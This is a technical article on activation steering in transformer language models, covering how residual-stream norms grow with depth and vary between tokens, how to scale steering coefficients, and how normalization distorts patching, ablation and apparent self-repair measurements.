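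The training data are also simplified so that every token belongs to exactly one concept and every context contains tokens of only one concept. A token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other. The theorems assume that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly. Under these conditions, steering multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M(z) is the average log-probability of z over contexts with the target concept, minus the average over contexts without it.

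The first theorem (3.3) says that most tokens become more likely up to some value of α and less likely after that. The probability p of a token changes with α at the rate

p × (M(z) − average of M)

where the average is over the steered model's current predictions. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so this average keeps rising. A token gains for as long as its own M is above the average and loses once the average has overtaken it. Only the tokens with the highest M rise throughout, and those with the lowest fall throughout.

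For example, a vocabulary might contain three tokens. Before steering, "happy" has a probability of 1 per cent and an M of 2, "glad" has 9 per cent and an M of 1, and "table" has 90 per cent and an M of 0.

| α | happy | glad | table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% |

"Glad" belongs to the target concept, but strong steering makes it less likely than it was before steering. According to the theorem, the probabilities of tokens outside the concept peak at lower coefficients than those of tokens inside it. There may thus be a useful range of α in which unrelated tokens are already becoming less likely but no single token has displaced the related ones. The peak also depends on the context, so the best coefficient may differ between prompts.

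The second theorem (3.6) adds up the tokens of a concept and shows that the total probability of the target concept always rises with α, along a roughly S-shaped curve. The third (3.8) concerns cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. For small α, cross-entropy increases by

½Vα²

where V is the variance of M(z) over the model's predictions, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum. A small edit in either direction therefore makes the predictions slightly worse.

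The simple model and the transformer behave differently at large α. Without normalization, the logits grow in proportion to α, so the probability of every token except those with the highest M falls exponentially. Cross-entropy then rises roughly linearly and never levels off. In a transformer, the final normalization layer keeps the logits bounded, so every token keeps some minimum probability, the limiting distribution can include several tokens, and cross-entropy has a ceiling. If cross-entropy levels off at large α, that is therefore good evidence that normalization is limiting the logits.

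### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked for these patterns in eleven transformers with 9 million to 8 billion parameters. Ten come from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families, and the eleventh is a one-layer GPT that they trained. For each of 12 concepts, including joy, evil and medicine, they generated 500 texts that express the concept. In their main experiments, they compared these with 500 texts that the model to be steered wrote from an empty prompt.

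To test the first theorem, the researchers tracked the eight most likely tokens at α = 200. As α increased, the probabilities of most of these tokens rose and then fell, while a few rose throughout. The dominant tokens at this strength mostly fit the concept. Steering towards joy favoured words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and steering towards medicine favoured "cardiovascular" and "clinical". For vectors rescaled to length 1, the researchers chose the dominant tokens at α = 2,000 instead.

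The match was weaker at early layers, where the dominant tokens were less often related to the concept. Proposition 4.1 may explain why. In the limit, the model applies W almost directly to the steering vector, without the processing that the layers in between normally add. A vector from an early layer needs more of that processing before it resembles a prediction. The simple model also predicts that the tokens with the highest M win. The researchers found this at the last layer, but not in general at intermediate ones. This difference makes sense, because an edit after the last layer leaves no R(α), and only the final normalization layer separates the transformer from the simple model.

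The researchers measured the probability of a concept by sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every coefficient. They used another language model, Gemma 3 12B, to judge whether each completion expressed the concept. The curves of probability against coefficient were mostly S-shaped, with more exceptions at early layers, in Llama 2 and for harder concepts such as lying. In some cases a punctuation mark became the most likely token, and the text degenerated. In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for evil rose early, dipped and rose again. The judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter judging prompt with counterexamples removed much of the early rise.

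These curves don't measure the quality of the text. Under the standard instruction, the judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence. A model that has stopped responding to its prompt and repeats "happiness" would therefore receive the top score for joy.

The cross-entropy results are cleaner and bear more directly on normalization. The researchers measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. In every model, the curve was U-shaped around α = 0, as the third theorem predicts. It flattened at large positive and negative coefficients, which Proposition 4.1 predicts but the simple model does not. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell as the researchers steered harder towards evil.

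Taimeskhanov and colleagues use these results to derive a two-step method that narrows the search for the coefficient α. The researcher first finds the largest α at which the output still depends on the prompt and has not collapsed onto a few tokens. They then search up to that value for the α that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the increase in cross-entropy below a chosen limit.

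### A coefficient of 2,000 in GPT-2

Turner and colleagues reported an exception they could not explain in their early experiments with GPT-2-XL. They subtracted the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger" and added the difference before layer 20, with a coefficient of 2,000. Given a prompt about a dead dog and a refused pay rise, the model still wrote fairly normal English. Another vector, the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", ruined the output at the same layer with a coefficient of only 100.

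Ulisse Mini, a co-author of that work, later explained in an online comment why the huge coefficient could be harmless. Mini examined the stream with a tuned lens, a tool that estimates the model's next-token prediction from the activations at each layer. At the positions that had received the vector, the prediction was already settled at layer 20, because the later layers added so little by comparison. Information about the edit reaches the other positions only through attention, which reads normalized vectors, so they receive the edited stream's direction but not its length. Raising the coefficient from 2,000 to 20,000 would therefore hardly change what they receive.

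This is consistent with Proposition 4.1, which requires an edit at every position. The "Anger" vector covered only the first two positions after the marker that opens the text. The model's predictions there no longer depended on the prompt, but the model continues the text from its prediction at the last position, where the stream kept its normal length and later layers could still affect it. Mini added that the later positions must also give the edited ones low attention scores, because otherwise the normalized vector alone could do considerable damage.

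The number of edited positions may also explain why the wedding vector failed. Its two phrases are five and seven words long, and the prompt, "I went up to my friend and said", has only eight. The edit therefore changed most of the prompt's positions, and at a coefficient of 100, it may well have overwhelmed the prompt's information there. Adding the vector at only one or two positions would test this explanation.

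## Why one coefficient has different strengths at different layers and tokens

How far an edit turns the residual stream depends on α/r, the coefficient divided by the stream's norm, so the same coefficient turns it less where the norm is larger. In most language models, the norm rises steeply with depth. Within a layer, it varies between tokens, slightly in some models and severalfold in others. The first token of a text can have a norm hundreds of times larger than the rest.

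### How fast the norm grows with depth

In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, the residual stream's norm r grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41 at every position except the first. This compounds to a factor of 1.045³⁶, or about 4.9, so a small edit of fixed length turns the stream about 4.9 times less at layer 41 than at layer 5. If α is a tenth of r at layer 5 and c is 0, the same edit turns the stream by 5.7° at layer 5 and 1.2° at layer 41.

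The late edit's effect on the output is not necessarily 4.9 times weaker. Unless later layers amplify or cancel it, a vector added at layer 5 keeps its length as the stream grows, so by layer 41 its own share of the stream is no larger than that of a vector added there. The early edit has an advantage because it also changes the outputs of the 36 layers in between, and it is still a large part of the input to the first of them.

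In several current models, the norm grows much faster. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how language models represent lengths of time, measured the average norm at the last token of its prompts in seven models. The table gives the norms for five of them, along with the turn that an edit of length 40 would cause if c were 0.

| Model | Norm, first layer | Norm, last layer | Growth | Turn, first layer | Turn, last layer |
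|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.7 | 3,015.6 | 192× | 69° | 0.8° |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 1,452.6 | 139× | 75° | 1.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 93.1 | 136× | 89° | 23° |
| Pythia-12B | 85.8 | 585.1 | 7× | 25° | 3.9° |
| Gemma-2-2B | 89.9 | 423.9 | 5× | 24° | 5.4° |

In Qwen3-1.7B, the edit would be much larger than the stream at the first layer and tiny relative to it at the last. A coefficient that works in one model is also a poor guide to what will work in another, because the final norms in the table differ by a factor of more than 30. In the study's other two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters, the norm grew 90-fold and 113-fold, so the growth factor neither rises nor falls steadily with the number of parameters.

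The norm does not always grow at a steady rate. In Qwen3-8B it grows by an average of about 15 per cent per layer over the whole depth, but *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured 33 per cent per layer in the base version, over a range of layers where it rose 4.4-fold. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) found two stages of growth in the Qwen3 family, with the sharper rise in roughly the last quarter of the layers. Moving an edit from 70 to 90 per cent of the depth may therefore weaken it far more than an equally long move in the first half. Vu and Nguyen found exponential growth in every model they tested, but the pattern differed even between models of the same family.

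### Why later layers write longer vectors

We should expect some growth in the residual stream's norm because every layer adds something to the stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives the simplest calculation. If L layers each add a vector of length 1 in an independent direction, the squared lengths add up and the norm reaches about √L. That is a factor of 5.1 for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and 6 for Pythia-12B, which has 36. Both are close to the measured growth.

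Layers adding vectors of equal length can't explain how much the residual stream's norm grows in Llama-3.1-8B. Even if all 32 layers wrote in the same direction, and each added a vector as long as the whole stream after the first layer, the norm would grow only 32-fold. The measured growth is 136-fold, so the later layers must write much longer vectors than the first.

The residual stream probably grows with depth because a layer can overshadow old content more easily than it can cancel it. Suppose the stream contains a vector of length 30 that the model no longer needs. To cancel it, a later sublayer has to write a vector of length 30 in the opposite direction. But the sublayer reads only the normalized stream, where 30 out of a norm of 100 looks the same as 60 out of a norm of 200, so it can't directly determine how much to subtract. It can overshadow the vector without that information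 by writing new content at a greater length, which makes the next normalization layer shrink everything older. *Learning in Compact Spaces* similarly argues that a layer's output must be about as long as the stream itself to overwrite it. If each layer's output is longer than the last by a similar percentage, the stream's norm grows exponentially.

The weights of GPT-2-XL partly support this explanation. Its attention weights grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. The MLPs in layers 30 to 43 produce outputs that grow at the matching rate even when their inputs are random vectors of a fixed size, so at least in those layers, the growth comes from the weights and not from a property of the residual stream that survives normalization. However, the random inputs give much larger outputs than real activations do, and none of the individual MLP weight matrices grows at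 the expected rate.

Csordás and colleagues noted that weight decay should discourage weights from growing. Sublayer outputs can still grow through the normalization gains, which training code often exempts from weight decay. *Learning in Compact Spaces* suggests that larger gains on the sublayers' inputs produce the longer outputs.

The first token also fits this explanation. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its vector is always the same if every text opens with the same marker. The model can then learn exactly how much to subtract at that position, which makes cancellation practical. This may be how a late sublayer of Llama 2 7B removes the massive activations described in the previous section.

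Designers can also prevent this growth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the accumulated stream by the square root of the number of sublayers so far. If the sublayer outputs are independent and equally large, the stream's norm stays roughly constant, and a fixed α has about the same relative strength at every depth. The division also shrinks any added vector. A vector added after sublayer 16 has half its original length by sublayer 64, since √(16/64) = ½. Relative to the stream, it shrinks as much as it would in a plain stream whose norm grows as √L.

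### How much the norm varies between tokens

Aparin and Gaintseva measured how much norms differ within a layer, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean). They ran seven models on samples from ten corpora, including web text, scientific papers, stories, news and code. The table gives the coefficient of variation at 75 per cent of each model's depth, averaged over the corpora.

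| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 150% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 221% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 100% | 21% |

For the Llama and Qwen models, a fixed α has a fairly even effect on last prompt tokens. With a mean norm of 100, a variation of 8 per cent, α = 40 and c = 0, a token one standard deviation below the mean turns by 23.5°, and one the same distance above it turns by 20.3°. With Gemma's variation of 53 per cent, the corresponding angles are 40° and 15°.

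A large part of the variation in the figures for all prompt tokens comes from the first few positions, especially the very first. In many models the first token is an attention sink, a position that draws a large share of the attention whatever the text is about, and it also has a very large norm. One such token is enough to produce a variation of several hundred per cent. If 99 tokens in a prompt have a norm of 1 and the first has a norm of 100, the mean is 1.99, the standard deviation is 9.85, and the coefficient of variation is 495 per cent, whereas without the first token the coefficient is zero. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the variation at each position settles to a steadier level after the first few tokens.

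The size of the spike depends on the model. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report that the norm at the first position peaks at 310 times the usual size at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, but at only 11 times at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* places the jump at layer 7 in both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. An edit that turns an ordinary token by 21.8° would turn a token with 310 times the norm by less than 0.1°. Steering the first token therefore changes its direction very little if α is fixed, but a great deal if α scales with the norm.

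Most steering happens while the model generates text, so the last column of the table is the most relevant. For the instruction-tuned models, the variation in norm among generated tokens is between 11 and 21 per cent, and the average norm hardly changes from one generated position to the next. For the Llama base model, the variation is 90 per cent when it writes without constraints.

### The high variation in Gemma-2-9B

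Gemma-2-9B is the outlier at the last prompt token. Its variation averaged 53 per cent, but was 17 per cent on biomedical questions, 52 per cent on code and 88 per cent on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the cause is Gemma's "post-norm architecture", which has an extra normalization layer on each sublayer's output.

There are two reasons to doubt this. First, output normalization gives every sublayer output the same length before the gain is applied, which by itself should make the norms of different tokens more alike. The gain could undo this, but nobody has shown that its effect is large enough.

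A smaller model with the same design behaves differently. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured norms on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and found that they varied by only 5 to 13 per cent in Gemma-2-2B from the fourth layer on. On questions from the same dataset, Aparin and Gaintseva found a variation of 51 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. Across eight models in the *Conditional Optimal Bridge* study, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the variation never exceeded 15 per cent from the fourth layer on. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also reports small variation within each layer for seven models from four families, including Gemma, although it used only 40 prompts per model.

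Output normalization alone therefore can't explain the 53 per cent. The cause could be specific to the 9B model, or it could be the choice of tokens. For example, the last-token norms would vary widely if only some of the sampled texts ended on a token with a massive activation. Comparing the norms separately for each kind of final token would test this.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification* attributes the small variation in other models to their width. In a vector with thousands of roughly independent coordinates, large and small squares average out, so the relative spread of the norm should fall as 1/√d. The paper reports that its own measurements follow this rule. But in Aparin and Gaintseva's measurements of the Llama family, the variation is slightly higher in the 70B model than in the much narrower 1B model. Their ten corpora are more varied than a set of 40 prompts, and differences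 between kinds of text don't average out over coordinates. Measuring the norms on the text one intends to steer is safer than assuming they are equal because the model is wide.

### The coefficient for a chosen concept score

As given earlier, the coefficient that brings a token to a chosen concept score γ is

α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

Both the norm and the starting score matter. Suppose that the target is γ = 0.5 and that a text contains two tokens:

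- Token A has r = 100 and c = 0.1. It needs α = 100 × (0.577 × 0.995 − 0.1) = 47.
- Token B has r = 300 and c = −0.2. It needs α = 300 × (0.577 × 0.980 + 0.2) = 230.

Token B needs almost five times the coefficient that token A does. A factor of 3 comes from its larger norm, and a factor of 1.6 from its pointing partly away from s. If both tokens receive 47, token B ends with a score of −0.04, so the edit has roughly cancelled its initial negative score. If both receive 230, token A ends at 0.92, and hardly any of its original content remains.

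The formula gives a negative coefficient when a token is already above the target. For example, a token with c = 0.7 needs α = −0.29r to reach a target of 0.5, and this negative coefficient pushes the token away from the concept. If the goal is a minimum score rather than an exact one, these tokens need no steering.

In one of the methods they compare, Aparin and Gaintseva apply the formula to each token separately. For the methods that use a single coefficient, they searched for the value that gave the target average score. This value differed greatly between models because the norms did, and Gemma needed a much wider search range than the others. Even when the average matches the target, the scores of individual tokens can be far from it. For example, a coefficient of 138 gives tokens A and B scores of 0.83 and 0.26, which average to 0.54 although neither score is close to the target.

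### Relative strength

A simpler remedy is to make the coefficient proportional to the norm. The edit becomes

h + ηrs

where η is the relative strength, α/r. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use this rule at every steered token, writing it as h + α‖h‖s. They explain that one fixed coefficient could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, and would not transfer between the three models they steer. With relative strength they could search the same range, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They also used it for four ways of constructing the direction s, so that any difference between these came from the direction and not from the length of the raw vector.

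The score after the edit then depends only on c and η:

γ = (c + η)/√(1 + 2cη + η²)

Two tokens with the same c therefore turn by the same angle, regardless of their norms or layers. The table shows the results of three rules for tokens A and B.

| Rule | α for A | Score of A | α for B | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient | 138 | 0.83 | 138 | 0.26 |
| Relative strength, η = 0.5 | 50 | 0.52 | 150 | 0.29 |
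| Matched to γ = 0.5 | 47 | 0.50 | 230 | 0.50 |

Relative strength removes the difference that comes from r but not the difference that comes from c. It is easier to apply than the matched coefficient because you don't need to know c.

It also makes strengths from different papers comparable. At c = 0, a relative strength of 0.2 gives a turn of 11°, 1 gives 45°, and 4 gives 76°.

Researchers use two versions of the rule. Xenos and colleagues multiply by the norm of each individual token. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the added vector by the average norm at the layer, so the coefficient is fixed within a layer and every token there receives the same vector. The two versions are nearly equivalent for ordinary tokens in Llama or Qwen, where norms vary little between tokens, but differ more in Gemma-2-9B.

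The per-token and per-layer versions differ most at the first token. The per-token version gives a token with 310 times the usual norm an edit 310 times as long, so it changes an attention sink's direction as much as any other token's. The per-layer version barely changes the sink, but the sink's norm inflates the average used to scale every edit. If one token in a 100-token prompt has 310 times the norm of the others, the mean is about four times an ordinary token's norm, so a nominal strength of 0.1 is about 0.4 for the other 99. Leaving the first position out of the average avoids this.

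### Differences that remain at equal relative strength

The same relative strength rotates two tokens' vectors by the same angle only if they have the same c. It also changes their norms. At c = 0, a relative strength of 0.5 lengthens the vector by 12 per cent and a strength of 1 lengthens it by 41 per cent, which weakens the effect of everything that later sublayers add. The lengthening compounds if the researcher steers at several layers and measures the norm afresh each time, because earlier edits have already increased the norm that sets the size of the next one. Ignoring what the sublayers add in between, three edits with η = 0.5 along the same direction double the norm of a vector that starts at c = 0, whereas three edits of half the original norm increase it by a factor of 1.8. Taking the norms from an unsteered run prevents this compounding.

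The gain also varies by layer, so it can lengthen a direction at one layer and shorten the same direction at another. The number of remaining layers matters too, because many later sublayers can build on an early edit or erase it, while an edit near the end goes almost directly into the logits.

Raj's experiments show how much the layer matters at a fixed relative strength. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination. In one test of side effects, Raj steered one behaviour with η set to 0.20 at each of seven depths and measured the change in the probability that the model would choose answers showing a different behaviour. The average absolute change was about 0.036 at 42 per cent depth and only 0.006 to 0.016 at the other six depths. Apart from differences in c, the turns should have been similar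 at all seven depths, so most of the gap must come from how the layers process the edit. The best layer for steering the intended behaviour also varied between models. It was at 35 to 52 per cent depth in the two Llama models and Mistral, and at 63 to 70 per cent in Qwen2.5.

General damage to the model followed relative strength more closely. Across 56 interventions, the rank correlation between η and the increase in prediction error on Wikipedia text was 0.82, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. Within individual models, it was 0.91 for Llama 3.1 and between 0.56 and 0.72 for the other three. The correlation between η and the loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems was weaker, at 0.57. So relative strength is a useful warning of damage, but Raj concludes that the layer and the coefficient still have to be chosen separately for each model.

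Steering near the end of a model can fail even when coefficients are scaled to the activation norm. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested how strongly individual features must be steered, using a fixed grid of coefficients multiplied by the norm at each layer. In a 2-billion-parameter model, steering at 92 per cent depth made the output incoherent. The norm there was about 188, compared with 75 two layers earlier, and the paper attributes the failure to the edit being about 2.5 times as long. That doesn't fully explain it, because an edit that grows in proportion to the norm turns the residual stream by the same angle as at the earlier layer. The small number of remaining layers may be a better explanation, since they left little computation to turn the edited activations into fluent text. In a 9-billion-parameter model at 86 per cent depth, most features instead needed stronger coefficients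 than the grid contained. Both results suggest that edits of equal strength relative to the norm can have different effects.

### How raw coefficients distort comparisons between models

Differences in norm can also make comparisons between models misleading. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited such comparisons across 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For each concept, such as Paris or Einstein, they subtracted the mean activation on neutral sentences from the mean activation on sentences about the concept. They first steered in the usual way, adding a fixed multiple of this raw difference at a fixed relative depth, and measured the probability of the concept's first token. In the Qwen3 family, the effect rose steadily from the 0.6B model to the 14B model, which made larger models look easier to steer.

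But the same coefficient changed the stream by a different amount in each model. The length of the raw difference ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the stream's norm, with no clear relation to model size. At c = 0 and a coefficient of 1, the edit turns the stream by 7° in one model and 15° in another. These differences could create an apparent rise or decline with model size.

Wu and colleagues then changed three things. They set the strength as a fraction of the norm. They chose the layer and strength using some concepts and tested them on others. They measured how much steering towards one concept raised its log-probability relative to that of a paired concept, such as Paris relative to Tokyo. With 24 concepts, steering worked at every model size, and the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of the number of parameters (95 per cent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). The trend was no longer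 significant, although the interval is compatible with a moderate one.

The norms alone do not explain the original trend. When Wu and colleagues kept the better measure but returned to raw coefficients at a fixed layer and strength, the slope was 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62, which is also not significant. They conclude that the trend required the combination of raw units, the first-token measure, and a fixed layer and strength. The evidence for this is weak, because the corresponding interval for normalized strengths with a separately chosen layer and strength ran from −2.87 to 4.05, so this part of the study had little chance of detecting a trend of any plausible size. The range from 0.12 to 0.27 is the firmer result because it directly measures how unequal the edits were.

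The results also depended on the choice of layer and strength. Wu and colleagues counted a concept as passing if steering towards it worked, steering towards its paired concept had the reverse effect, and random directions did neither. When they fixed the strength at the full norm and made the edit two-thirds of the way through each model, the share of concepts that passed ranged from 25 to 88 per cent across the five Qwen3 sizes. When they chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, the share ranged from 71 to 100 per cent. Every model then did best at about 80 per cent depth, but the best strength differed between models. The effect rose with relative strength up to a low or intermediate value, then fell as the edit degraded the output. Wu and colleagues therefore warn that dividing by the norm makes edits more comparable but does not guarantee equal effects.

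## How normalization distorts patching and ablation

Patching and ablation have no coefficient to tune, so the edit itself determines how much the norm of the stream changes. The effect of normalization then depends on how much of the stream the edit replaces. Swapping the whole stream at one position brings in the norm of the donor, the run that supplies the activation. Swapping or deleting one component changes the denominator that normalization uses to scale all the other components.

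### Replacing the whole stream

Suppose a researcher overwrites a stream of norm r with a donor's stream of norm r*. Attention still brings in information from the original run's earlier positions, but that information has less weight when the stream's norm is larger, as also happens when steering increases the norm. If r* is larger than r, the original context has less influence on the patched run, and the patch may seem to carry more of the behaviour than it does. A smaller r* has the opposite effect.

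The distortion should be small when the two prompts differ only in one name or place, because norms at the last prompt token vary by less than 10 per cent in the Llama and Qwen models that Aparin and Gaintseva measured. It can be large when a patch moves an activation between positions, especially to or from the first token. Repeating the patch with the donor's vector rescaled to norm r tests for the distortion. Rescaling does not change the next sublayer's input, so any difference between the two patches comes from the relative weight of later sublayers' outputs.

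How a researcher corrupts the prompt can also change the norm. One common method adds random noise to the embeddings of the key words, with three times the embeddings' standard deviation. If the coordinates of an embedding average about zero, the noise makes it about √(1 + 3²), or 3.2, times as long, so the outputs of the first sublayers have roughly a third of their usual weight at those positions. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this method with swapping the key words for related ones. When they restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. They suspect that noise puts the model in states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend swapping words. They did not test whether the longer embeddings contribute to the gap.

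### Removing one component

Now suppose that the stream has norm 100, that one component contributed a vector of length 60, and that everything else adds up to a vector of length 80 at right angles to it. Zero ablation removes the first vector and leaves the second. The next RMSNorm, with a gain of 1, then divides by 80/√d instead of 100/√d, so everything else reaches the next sublayer 1.25 times as large, although no other component has changed its output. In the notation used for steering, this is an edit with α = −60 and c = 0.6.

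Suppose the next normalization layer is the final one, and the component contributed 3 to the correct token's logit while everything else contributed 8, for a total of 11. After the ablation, everything else contributes 8 × 1.25 = 10. The logit falls by only 1, so the component looks a third as important as its contribution of 3 suggests. If it had contributed only 1.5, deleting it would have raised the logit from 9.5 to 10.

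The size and direction of the distortion depend on the angle between the component and the rest of the stream. The table keeps their lengths at 60 and 80 and varies the cosine of the angle between them. It also shows the effect of replacing the component with an unrelated vector of length 60, at right angles to the rest, instead of deleting it.

| Cosine between component and rest | Norm before | Norm after deletion | Rest multiplied by | Norm after replacement | Rest multiplied by |
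|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 121.7 | 80 | 1.52 | 100 | 1.22 |
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 | 100 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 72.1 | 80 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.72 |

In the middle row, replacing the component causes no rescaling, because the new vector makes up for the lost length. In the first row, the component and the rest of the stream had been reinforcing each other, so replacement still enlarges the rest. In the last row, the component was partly cancelling the rest, as many sublayer outputs do in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, according to Csordás and colleagues. Removing it lengthens the stream, so normalization shrinks everything else, which can make the component look more important than it is.

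A single attention head usually contributes far less than 60 per cent of the stream's norm, so the factors in a real experiment are closer to 1. They still matter because they multiply the whole logit, not just the head's small part of it.

### Rescaling that looks like self-repair

Ablating a component often changes the output less than researchers expect. This is called self-repair, and the usual explanation is that later components change their behaviour to compensate. Normalization can have the same effect even if they don't. When the ablation shrinks the denominator in the normalization layer, every other component contributes more to the logit.

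Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They define a head's direct effect as the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, excluding its effects through later components. They replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which is called resample ablation. Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in the direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 loses nearly all of it, and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is about 0.3.

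A short calculation gives the part that comes from normalization. Let L be the logit before the ablation, ΔD the change in the head's direct effect, and S and S′ the final denominators before and after. If only the final normalization layer comes after the head, the new logit is (S/S′)(L + ΔD), and the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1)L + (S/S′)ΔD

The first term is the change from rescaling the original logit. If that logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2 per cent change in the denominator offsets more than half of the head's effect. If the ratio is above 15/14.5, or about 1.034, removing the head raises the logit even though the head's direct effect is positive.

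In some Pythia models, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer read the same input in parallel, so only the final normalization could compensate for ablating a last-layer head. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair in this layer. They measured one last-layer head in Pythia-160M over a million tokens and kept the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Resample ablation shrank the normalization denominator on 90.66 per cent of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75 per cent and zero ablation on 100 per cent. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been supporting it.

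Rushing and Nanda suggest that components which help predict the same token tend to write in similar directions, as in the first row of the table above. Keeping only the tokens where the head has a large direct effect would select for these cases.

To compare normalization with other causes of self-repair, they ablated a head and held the outputs of all later components fixed, once with the final denominator also fixed and once with it free to change. They estimated that the denominator accounts for "possibly 30%" of self-repair. This figure is rough because they picked the two Pythia-160M heads for showing the effect well, and self-repair varied enormously from token to token. Much of the rest came from later computation, including a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components wrote and have less to erase when a head is ablated.

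The size of the distortion also depends on the output measure. The formula still holds when L is the difference between two logits. If the correct answer's logit is 2.5 above the alternative's, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.05 to the difference, whereas it adds 0.30 to a single logit of 15. The logit difference therefore makes the distortion smaller in absolute terms, though Zhang and Nanda recommend it for other reasons, such as its ability to detect components that hurt performance.

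### Freezing the denominators

A researcher can switch off the rescaling by reusing the denominators from the unedited run:

1. Run the model without the edit and record the denominator at every normalization layer and token position.
2. Run it again, still without the edit, dividing by the recorded numbers. The output should not change, so this step tests the code.
3. Run it with the edit, again dividing by the recorded numbers.
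4. Run it with the edit in the ordinary way, so that every normalization layer computes a new denominator. The difference between this run and the previous one is the effect of the rescaling.

With a fixed denominator, RMSNorm only multiplies each coordinate by a constant, so the contributions of different components add up without affecting one another. The same is true of LayerNorm, because subtracting the mean is linear.

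In step 3, the later sublayers still respond to the edit, so isolating the direct effect also requires holding their outputs at the recorded values. The change in a logit is then exactly what the component wrote in that token's direction, divided by the old denominator. For the component of length 60, this gives the full contribution of 3.

A frozen run does not show what the model would do without the component, because the real model would compute a new denominator. In the example, the real model's logit would be 10, whereas the frozen run gives 8. Freezing also feeds the sublayers inputs that they never receive in ordinary use. In this case, the normalized vector has only 80 per cent of its normal length before the gain. The next sublayer may respond oddly to such an input, and larger edits increase this risk.

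Even for a single attention head, the measured effect depends heavily on whether the normalization denominator is held fixed or recomputed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the difference for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream and recorded the change in the correct token's logit, first with the old denominator and then with a recomputed one. On average, the two results differed by 49 per cent of the typical size of the effect (95 per cent confidence interval 30 to 66). They use "direct effect" for the version with the recomputed denominator, while Rushing and Nanda use it for the version with the old one, so comparing direct effects across papers requires checking which version each paper means.

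### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

If rescaling can look like self-repair, some of the reported backup components might be artefacts. The best-known examples come from a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Earlier work identified eight other heads, the backups, that take over when researchers remove the name movers.

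*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recorded the handover. The table shows how much each group of heads directly contributes to the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

| Heads | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Total lead, including other components | 2.57 | 2.29 |

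The final denominator can't explain this by itself, because changing it multiplies every direct contribution by the same positive number. That number would have to be about 3 to account for the backup heads, and no positive number turns −0.77 into 0.39. But removing the name movers also changes the denominators of earlier normalization layers, which could alter what the later heads compute.

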